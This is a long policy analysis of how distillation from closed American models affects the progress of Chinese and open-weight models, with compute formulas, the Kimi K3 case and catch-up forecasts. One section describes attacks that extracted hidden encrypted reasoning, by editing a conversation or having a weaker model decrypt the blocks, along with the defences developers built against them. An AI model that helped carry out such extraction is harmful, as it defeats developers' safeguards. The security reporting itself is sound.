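Some evidence does not depend on Anthropic. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. These documents show that distillation is common, but they mostly concern smaller, cheaper systems, so they don't show how much it helps the best open models.

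### From exchanges to training tokens

Interconnects converts the February counts into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, 8 to 20 times the roughly 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect on its V4 model.

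The assumed length is generous. The examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students averaged 5,355 tokens, including the full reasoning, which Claude normally hides. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 88 billion tokens. Epoch AI suggests 100 billion for MiniMax alone, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. All of these totals are still several times the size of Olmo 3's set.

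For September, the same assumption gives 1.8 to 4.5 trillion tokens, which approaches the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. The amount of new text is probably far smaller. When a model works as a coding agent, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so counting tokens per exchange counts the same text many times.

Not all the collected text ends up in a training set, either. Lambert says developers mostly use other companies' models to process and refine data they already have, and that this work takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. Some of the exchanges may also have gone into closed models, since Alibaba does not publish the weights of all its models.

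### Why distillation may save several-fold but not tenfold

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the frontier companies' computing power could make up the difference. Ho's question covers both Chinese developers and developers of open models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

His argument depends on the follower making gains that the leader doesn't, because only those help it catch up. If a new method makes every company's training twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

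Ho doubts that compute-poor developers invent better methods faster, because inventing them takes experiments, which require compute. Copying methods is quicker. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research. Frontier companies can also copy methods from their competitors, especially from developers who publish them.

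Distillation helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. Ho bases his estimate of a several-fold saving on Olmo 3, OpenAI's mini models and the models distilled from R1, though he admits it is unclear how savings in tokens or parameters translate into savings in compute.

Ho doubts a tenfold saving from distillation mainly because the gains shrink when he looks at a broad set of abilities instead of one benchmark. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. He calls his conclusion a weak guess. If he is right, most developers with little compute would still fall short of the frontier.

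### Turning the saving into months

To express the saving in months, let k be the compute multiplier from distillation and g the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows in a year. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. After t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). Setting this equal to k gives

t = 12 × ln k / ln g.

If computation grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, g is 5. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, g is 15. The table gives the result in months, with a middle column for g = 13, the value implied by an estimate discussed below.

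| Factor k | g = 5 | g = 13 | g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| 16 | 21 | 13 | 12 |

"Several-fold" could therefore mean anywhere from five to thirteen months. Uncertainty about g and uncertainty about k contribute about equally to that range.

Other writers use still lower growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which implies that g is between about 3 and 10. A fourfold saving would then equal 7 to 14 months.

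The formula assumes that distillation has the same effect as having k times as much compute, for every ability at once. This does not hold for R1's students, which saved far more compute on mathematics than on science questions. The formula also assumes that g stayed steady over the period. Finally, k has to refer to the same kind of compute as the gap it is meant to offset. Ho's figure for R1's students covers pre-training, whereas a comparison of companies' total compute also includes experiments and serving customers.

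### Estimates of the lag without distillation

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months, so the lack of distillation could add nearly another three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan made his estimate.

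ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes a more explicit method from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with models distilled from R1, that distillation erases about 6.5 months of that lead.

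These numbers imply that g is about 13. At that rate, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, and is within Ho's several-fold range.

The claim that distillation closes half the gap is more robust than the estimate in months because it doesn't depend on the growth rate. If R is the leader's advantage in compute, distillation offsets ln k / ln R of the gap.

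| Factor k | Tenfold compute gap | Sixteenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 78% | 65% |

So under this model, any several-fold saving offsets a large part of the handicap. But the result depends on k, for which there is little evidence.

IFP's figures also fit the reported lag suspiciously well. If compute alone predicts a lag of 13 months and distillation recovers 6.5, the remaining 6.5 months match the lag that 80,000 Hours reports. That leaves no net gain from copied methods, hired staff, cheaper training data or the Chinese developers' own efficiency. If any of these helped, either compute alone would have put Chinese models more than 13 months behind, distillation recovered less than 6.5 months, or obstacles specific to Chinese companies cancelled out the help.

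One could instead estimate the total help by subtracting the measured lag from the lag predicted from compute, but the result depends heavily on the assumed gap and g. With a tenfold gap and a g of 15, the predicted lag is about 10 months, so the total help is less than four months. With a sixteenfold gap and a g of 5, the predicted lag is nearly 21 months, and the total help is about 14 months.

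ChinaTalk (December 2026) estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any fast following, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Distillation is one part of drafting, which also includes efficiency gains that American developers have already proven, published research, theft, and training data or RL environments that get cheaper with age. A developer that waits a few months might buy the same environments for a tenth of the price.

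ChinaTalk's estimate covers much more than IFP's but comes to nearly the same number of months. It starts from IFP's 6.5 months and adds only a little for everything else, so the two estimates are not independent. Ho also thinks distillation is the largest part of fast following, though he expresses much less confidence about its size.

ChinaTalk thinks the American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies wait longer to release their models. If IFP's 13 months refer to what companies have built, they should be compared with this longer lag of around nine months. All fast following together would then be worth only about four months. Open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, which is consistent with the longer lag.

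Anthropic argues that action against both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is lobbying for both measures, and its forecast doesn't separate their effects.

### Kimi K3 as a case

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, published a rough breakdown of where the model's capabilities came from. MTS Live's *America First* reports the breakdown and concludes that, if it is roughly right, slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too. But MTS Live does not know how confident Leech is in the numbers, and calls its own reasoning speculation.

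In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi says distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's gains, but nowhere near all of them. He thinks many come from its size, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so it made no unusual jump that a new source of data would need to explain.

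Zvi cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining is about eight months behind the closed frontier. His own median estimate for the whole model is six months. If both estimates are right, Moonshot's post-training closed about two months of the gap. Distillation can explain only part of that gain, because post-training also includes Moonshot's own RL. But without a teacher model to distill from, the post-training might have been further behind than the pretraining, so distillation could have contributed more than two months.

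Zvi thinks K3 learned largely from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert considers this unlikely. The dates support Lambert's view. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June, after the US government barred non-Americans from using it. Moonshot announced K3 five weeks later. K3 could still have learned from earlier versions of Claude.

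Moonshot says changes to K3's structure, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. By the formula, that is worth four to seven months, about as much as distillation is estimated to contribute. But closed developers also improved their methods in that period, so a gain over Moonshot's own previous model doesn't show that the company caught up by that amount. The data changes could also include distilled data.

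### The case that RL does most of the work

Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking. Training on a teacher's text once supplied a far larger share of a model's gains after pretraining, but as developers have scaled up RL, more of the final performance comes from the student's own attempts. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their compute for RL-related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024.

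Lambert still sees a use for distillation when a developer enters a field where closed models are far ahead. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems. A developer could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. The developer would then have to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL before its model approached the level of GLM-5.2 or K3.

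Beren goes further: he sees distilled data as mostly a "cold start" for RL, and he credits RL with the large gains. In his experience, the difficult parts of RL are building varied environments, stopping models from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and keeping the training stable, none of which a teacher model's text solves.

Beren also argues that closed developers have teachers of their own, in the form of human experts. American companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers get similar material from American models because it costs less. He thinks they could hire experts in China if they lost access to those models.

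That substitution may take longer than he suggests. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, found no full-fledged industry supplying them with such data. One team that tried local vendors found the quality poor. The author still expects a data industry to appear once there is demand, and considers losing distillation a temporary setback.

Interconnected also predicted that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax would depend on distillation far more than developers inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later counts don't fit this prediction well, because Alibaba accounts for by far the largest volume, and ChinaTalk says the counts also include Xiaomi. Collecting a lot of text doesn't show that a company depends on it, but companies with their own data evidently still collect it.

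Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese developers' progress.

### Both accounts against the same evidence

In DeepSeek's own experiments, having a teacher mattered much more for a small model than for a large one, at least in competition mathematics. On AIME 2024, the 32B model distilled from R1 beat the 32B model trained by RL alone by about 26 points. But R1-Zero, which is twenty times larger and was also trained by RL alone, came within two points of R1.

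This weakens IFP's estimate. The leading open models are larger than R1 or closer to its size than to its students', so an estimate based on the students may overstate how much compute distillation saves the larger models. Those students were also trained on R1's complete reasoning, whereas Anthropic tries to hide Claude's. But Beren concedes that training without a cold start was less efficient and produced a "slightly wonky" model, so even a large model could save compute by using a teacher.

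Comparing companies gives little sign that more distillation leads to better models. In February, Anthropic attributed nearly four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and almost ninety times as many as to DeepSeek. Yet Zvi lists ten moments between R1 and K3 when observers might have thought China had caught up. The list includes several models from DeepSeek and Moonshot but none from MiniMax. If the volume of collected text were the main cause of progress, MiniMax should have been ahead. This is a crude test, since the companies also differ in compute and talent and may have distilled from other models.

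SCSP says that within a day of a new Claude release, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model, which suggests its engineers thought the teacher mattered. Lambert's point that the strongest model is often not the best teacher may be true for research teams with fixed recipes, but it may not describe what MiniMax found useful.

Changes over time don't distinguish between the two accounts either. Between February and September 2026, the reported volumes rose more than tenfold. In July, Interconnects judged that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk from a debated 6 to 9 months to about 3 to 5. But open developers were also building larger models and expanding their RL. According to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot's report on K3 describes training the model as an agent in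 51 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which it could act.

Chinese models caught up fastest before the campaigns that Anthropic later described. They trailed American models by 26 points in September 2023 and by 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart. OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek also dates from this period, but OpenAI gave no count, so the volume of distillation behind that convergence is unknown.

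Differences between subjects might be better evidence of how much distillation contributes. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have copied most in agentic coding and are also closest to American models there. That is consistent with a large role for distillation, but reinforcement learning could also explain the small gap, since it works well when a program can check the code automatically.

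Cyber capabilities are a better test, because closed models refuse many cyber requests and so provide less text to learn from. One security tester quoted by Zvi found that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his benchmarks, and another commentator suggested that the teacher's safeguards could be responsible. If nearly all of K3's ability came from RL, a model that codes so well ought to be good at finding flaws in code. However, a different tester found K3 similar to GPT-5.5 on a private cyber benchmark, and any weakness may only mean that Moonshot didn't train for these tasks.

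The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lambert and Beren ask which stage of training produces most of the final score, while Khan and IFP ask how much later Chinese models would arrive without distillation. A cold start could add few points directly and still save months of searching for problems that RL can learn from, while a stage that adds many points might be easy to replace. ByteDance has given up distilling other companies' models and admits that it is falling behind as a result, which suggests that replacing distillation takes at least some time.

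### A share of the gap and a share of the progress

Distillation could close half the gap between open and closed models without accounting for half of open models' progress. If it puts open models 6.5 months ahead of where they would otherwise be, that lead is worth about 8 ECI points at the closed frontier's pace of 14 to 15 points a year. The best open models gained roughly 27 points between DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2.6.

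If distillation gave DeepSeek-V2 no advantage and K2.6 all 8 points, it explains about 30% of the rise between them. If it already added 8 points when DeepSeek-V2 was released, it explains none of the rise, but losing it would still set open models back by half a year.

Distillation's contribution probably grew at first. Broad imitation of ChatGPT brought almost no gain in 2023, while reasoning traces brought large gains by early 2025. Lambert and the compute-based estimates leave the most doubt about what has happened since. Reported volumes of teacher text have risen, but if Lambert's account of RL is right, each token now contributes less to the finished model.

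## What happens if the teachers are closed off or slow down?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made it much harder for outsiders to extract their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic estimates that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. If open models depend heavily on closed teachers, the gap between open and closed models should soon widen. Some reports suggest that it is widening, but the United States also tightened Chinese developers' access to chips in the same months, which could widen the gap too.

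### How outsiders extracted hidden reasoning

Closed developers hide their models' reasoning but still send it to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software returns these encrypted blocks with each new message so the model can continue from its earlier thinking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a weakness in this setup that let a user get Claude to decrypt a block and print the reasoning by editing the conversation before it.

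In a related attack in early July 2026, independent researchers got a weaker model to write out in plain text the encrypted reasoning of a frontier model from the same company. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer repeat the attack after the companies responded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In late July OpenAI logged 16,000 similar extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, but it did not say how many succeeded.

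Anthropic's API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic also runs two classifiers that look for extraction attempts, and bans accounts sometimes less than two hours after a campaign begins. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes failed attempts more expensive.

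The check on edited conversations still doesn't cover older accounts on some models. On Claude Opus 5.5 and three others, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. It covers all accounts only on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 500 tries to recover earlier reasoning, up from about two. But these are laboratory results, and real attackers may find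 methods that OpenAI did not test.

### What the 90–99% cut covers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the 90–99% figure, which refers to reasoning, and calls the evidence early. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Nobody outside the company has audited the count, which omits any extraction that Anthropic fails to detect. It also covers only Anthropic's own platform, and distillers may have moved to other companies' models.

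Even a 90% cut could leave enough text to be useful. Anthropic counted 180 million exchanges over five months, and cutting them all by 90% would leave 18 million. At the average length of R1's training examples, those would contain about 96 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A 99% cut would leave about 10 billion tokens, half the size of that set. Developers also keep the text they collected before the cut, although it will become less valuable as better closed models are released.

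The rest of a closed model's output is still visible. ChinaTalk notes that when Claude works as a coding agent, most of its tools run on the customer's own computer, so the customer sees every file it edits and every test it runs. A developer can train on these actions, check the code by running it, and then apply RL. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Chinese resellers that offer access to Claude through foreign proxies sometimes sell their users' conversations as training data.

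OpenAI has tested how much the exact reasoning adds. It trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other only on what customers see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool use. After SFT, the copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tests. After further RL, it did better only when the models could use the most computation tested to answer, while the other copy did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

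OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. That may be true at the highest capability levels, which matter most for comparisons with the frontier. But the study suggests that losing the teacher's exact reasoning sets back developers that already do a lot of RL much less than losing the teacher altogether would. This is a single internal study in one field. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards matter, so the mixed result is easier to believe.

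### Keeping the strongest models off the market

A company can prevent distillation more reliably by not selling the model or by offering it only to selected customers. Concern about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the White House to create what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes as a de facto system of government approval for frontier models.

Followers seem to care about getting the newest teacher quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax switched much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training, so the switch probably came in time to affect that model.

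In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. If that happened, it would show that restricting one model does not stop followers from matching it within about eight months. But the followers could have learned from other strong closed models that went on general sale in the meantime, so it would not show that they can do without teachers.

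### ByteDance stops distilling

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is the closest example of a developer testing what happens without teacher models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. He acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times, which relies on the Chinese technology blog LatePost's paraphrase of his remarks. His reason was that distillation can keep closing the gap with the frontier but makes it difficult to overtake. ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because its other businesses bring in large revenues.

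American chip controls also affect ByteDance's Chinese rivals, so they probably don't explain why it fell behind them. This makes the case more informative than a change that affects every Chinese developer at once. Zhang also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision, although a founder might prefer to blame a principled choice for poor results that had other causes. The case suggests that distillation helps, but it can't be used to estimate by how much, because Hindustan Times gives no figure for how far the company has fallen behind.

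### What has happened since

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six months now, if the crackdown on distillation works. The starting figure is Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models, so the article mixes the gap between open and closed models with the gap between Chinese and American ones. On private benchmarks, open models were already 8 to 10 months behind before the new safeguards.

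The latest gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index cannot be compared directly with June's, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. In June the best open model scored 51 and the best closed model 60, a gap of 9 points. Tom's Hardware now gives 47 for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18. The change in scale is visible in the best open score, which fell by four points even though open models have almost certainly improved since June.

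Chinese developers also lost access to computing power during the same period. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on chip sales to China, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling now that closed labs hide their models' reasoning, while also moving its software to Huawei's chips. If its next model disappoints, either change could be the cause.

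Most of the open models available for comparison are also too old to show the effect of the safeguards. For example, Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude's capabilities while developing GLM-5.3, so the model was trained at least partly before the safeguards. How much the distillation helped is disputed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the model's progress did not come mainly from distillation. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, with about 750 billion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion.

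Licensing could also separate the Chinese gap from the open one, since Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API.

### Can a follower overtake?

A student that only imitates has nothing to copy once it reaches its teacher's level. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Researchers at Chinese companies say that relying on distillation may also leave developers without the infrastructure they would need if AI systems began building their own successors. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used answers from OpenAI's o1 to train a Qwen model, similarly warned in a 2024 paper that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

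After distillation, a developer can use RL to push the student past its teacher. But closed developers also use RL, usually with far more computing power, and they may have released a better model by the time the student passes its teacher. To overtake the frontier, the student has to improve faster than the teacher's successors do.

A developer can also learn from several teachers. Suppose one closed model scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, while another scores 70 and 90, so each averages 80. A student that came within five points of the better teacher in each subject would average 85 and lead on an index that averages the two, though a closed model would still be ahead in each subject. Xiaomi's merged model came close to the best of its teachers, but it learned from their full output probabilities, and an outsider would mostly have only text.

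A student model can surpass a larger teacher, as happened when Claude Sonnet was ahead of Claude Opus. However, an outside developer lacks the advantages of owning both models. GLM-5.3's lead over the much larger Kimi K3 is evidence that outside developers can also get strong performance from a smaller model, but K3 was not a frontier model.

These replies show that the limit on imitation does not apply to developers who also do their own research, though none shows that open models will overtake closed ones. For those developers, the outcome depends on how fast they can improve on their own.

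### Why a steady gap reveals so little

The following model is an illustration made for this text, with invented values. Let G be the frontier's score minus the best open model's score. The frontier rises by r points a year. The open score rises by h points a year from its developers' own work, plus k points a year for every point of the gap, because a more distant leader offers more to learn from. The gap then changes at a rate of

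dG/dt = r − h − kG.

It stops changing when G equals (r − h)/k. If G₀ is the gap at the start and G* is this final value, the gap after t years is

G* + (G₀ − G*)e^(−kt).

Take r = 15, roughly the recent pace of the closed frontier on the ECI. A dependent follower with h = 7 and k = 1 settles at (15 − 7)/1 = 8 points behind. A self-reliant follower with h = 11 and k = 0.5 settles at (15 − 11)/0.5, which is also 8. Someone who had seen only a steady eight-point gap could not tell which follower they were looking at, however long the record was. But the two react differently when conditions change:

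| Change | Gap of the dependent follower | Gap of the self-reliant follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Frontier slows to 10 points a year, after 1 year | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| The same, after 3 years | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| The same, in the long run | 3 | −2 (ahead) |
| All learning from the leader stops, after 1 year | 16 | 12 |

When the frontier slows, the self-reliant follower catches up after a little over three years. The formula then predicts a lead that settles at two points, which is unrealistic because the formula slows the follower down once it is ahead. If learning from the leader ended when the two were level, the lead would keep growing by one point a year.

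If the teachers slow down, it takes a long time to tell which kind of follower open developers are. After a year, the gaps differ by only 0.7 points, far less than the uncertainty in an ECI score. A complete cut-off is more informative, because the gaps differ by four points after a year. Real safeguards are much weaker than a cut-off, though, since k also includes published research, hired staff and visible text.

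The model also shows why chip restrictions make the effect of the safeguards so hard to interpret. In the first year, the dependent follower's gap would grow by about three points if the safeguards halved k, and by almost exactly the same amount if chip controls instead cut h from 7 to 2 and left k unchanged.

If the frontier sped up to r = 20, perhaps because AI systems did more of the research, the dependent follower would settle 13 points behind and the self-reliant one 18. The self-reliant follower would end up further behind because it gains less from the leader as the leader pulls away. This supports the water-skier comparison in one respect, since a developer that learns a lot from the frontier speeds up when the frontier does.

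### An American slowdown

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research institute GovAI, replies that people overestimate what China could do alone.

In the model's terms, Qian argues that h is low and would not rise much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cannot use the extra power to train AI without advanced chips. These points explain why China would be slow to accelerate, but they do not measure how fast its developers already improve on their own.

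Amodei's limit is also too strict if followers slow down as they get closer, as they do in the formula from *Agreements Have a Clock*. At 15 points a year, an eight-point gap is a lag of 6.4 months. But if the frontier stopped completely, the self-reliant follower would need 7.4 months to catch up, and the dependent follower would need 9.1 months.

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers a less drastic slowdown, in which the United States limits companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. It predicts that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute delays progress less than one might expect. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, halving it once sets a company back by about three months. A lasting limit on the growth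 of effective compute would be more serious, because it would lower r year after year.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, but the size of the lag does not determine how fast they would improve. If the lag stayed constant, Chinese models would be improving as fast as American ones without help, and they would catch up if American progress slowed for long enough. At 15 points a year, a lag of 13.5 months is about 17 points. If the frontier slowed to 10 points a year and Chinese models kept gaining 15 without help, they would catch up in almost three and a half years. If chip shortages slowed them too, they would take longer or might never catch up.

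### Delayed releases

The other policy ChinaTalk considers is for companies to keep developing at full speed but test their models for longer before release. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve the true American lead and might widen it, since Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. If distillation and other help save them about six months, delaying the release of each new American model by another six months could cancel much of the benefit of catching up during the delay.

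The result is similar in the illustrative model, but the public gap and the true gap move in opposite directions at first. Suppose closed developers switch from releasing models immediately to holding each one for six months, while followers learn only from released models. For the first six months, closed developers release nothing better, and the public gap shrinks from 8 points to about 2 for the dependent follower and 1.4 for the self-reliant one. Observers would probably report that open models had nearly caught up. Meanwhile, the unreleased frontier has risen by 7.5 points, so the true gap has grown to 9.6 and 8.9 points, respectively.

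Once releases resume at the old pace, the public gap returns towards 8 points and the true gap grows towards 15.5. In practice the true gap would probably grow by less, because some knowledge leaves a company before it releases its models, for example when researchers change jobs.

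## What dates do the forecasting methods give?

Most calculations predict that an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and June 2027, and the latest estimates fall in that autumn. Forecasts of when open models will match the newest closed model vary far more. Depending on the data, the trend lines for open and closed models cross in 2027, in 2030 or never.

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient target because it stays fixed. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 167 on the ECI. A forecaster can predict when open-weight models will match it by adding a constant lag to its release date, extending the trends of open and closed models, or estimating the effects of compute, distillation and release policy separately.

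### Adding a constant lag

The simplest method needs only a release date and a lag. The lags below are the main estimates from the earlier sections.

| Lag | What it compares | Date for Astra's level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Open and closed models, on the ECI | January 2027 |
| 7 months | Chinese and American models, on the ECI | April 2027 |
| 9 months | Open and closed models, on private benchmarks | June 2027 |
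| 13–14 months | Chinese and American models, without any fast following | October or November 2027 |

The January date is for a statistical tie. Under Epoch AI's strict rule, the lag is six months and the date is March 2027.

Adding a constant lag to a closed model's launch date gives a match date that is much too early if the model is far ahead of its own trend. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 6.1 months on fitted ECI trend lines, but that they will need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is mostly because Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 was about five months ahead of the American trend when Anthropic launched it in April 2026.

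Astra is closer to its trend, at most about two months ahead. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from the record scores of o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3 gives 164 to 167 points for 3 September 2026. The dates in the table may therefore be up to about two months too early.

An average lag also hides large differences between open models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far several well-known models trailed the closed frontier on the day their developers published the weights. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Adding these lags to Astra's release date gives dates from 6 November 2026 to 25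 February 2027. Raschka chose flagship models, so the list omits weaker releases that would have had longer lags.

Anthropic has since announced a stronger model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). If open models lag by four to nine months, one would match Claude Fable 5.2 between March and August 2027.

### Checking the date against Kimi K3's score

A forecaster can also start from the best open model and estimate how long open models would take to reach Astra's score of 167. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and SCSP reports its ECI score as 158, nine points below Astra. If open models improve at the closed frontier's pace of 14 to 15 points a year, they would gain nine points in 7.2 to 7.7 months and reach 167 in late February or early March 2027. This agrees with the March date from the six-month lag.

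The nine-point gap is correct only if both scores come from similar versions of the index. In July, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, when Claude Fable 5's score was 160. SCSP's later figures are 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. Both models gained about the same amount, so new test results had probably shifted the whole scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also gives a five-point gap on 1 September, two days before Astra came out. Subtracting K3's July score from Astra's September score would give a gap of 11.5 points and move the forecast to late April or May, an error of about two months.

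Using the closed frontier's pace for open models is also a simplification. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year and Z.ai's 16.2. Covering K3's nine points would take until 11 March at Moonshot's pace, or 4 February at Z.ai's. The choice of pace matters less here than the choice of scores, because the distance is short.

Actual releases will probably come somewhat later than these dates, because open developers publish new flagships only every few months. Moonshot's last three came out 87 and 111 days apart. If Moonshot were the only open developer and each of its models scored exactly on the trend line, its first model to score 167 or more would arrive an average of about seven weeks after the line reaches that score. Other developers release models in between, so the real delay should be shorter.

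### What Kimi K3.1 Pro changes

Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. If it continued K3's trend, it would score about 162.5 on the ECI, and the forecast would stay at late February or early March. Each point above or below 162.5 would move the date about 25 days earlier or later, respectively.

Results from other indexes conflict on how close K3.1 Pro is to Astra. On the Progress Index, Raschka finds that K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, two days before Astra. Astra may score higher than Fable 5.1 on that index, so K3.1 Pro has not necessarily matched Astra.

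The gap looks much larger on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of this version.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 46 | 57 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 34% | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 45% | 72% |
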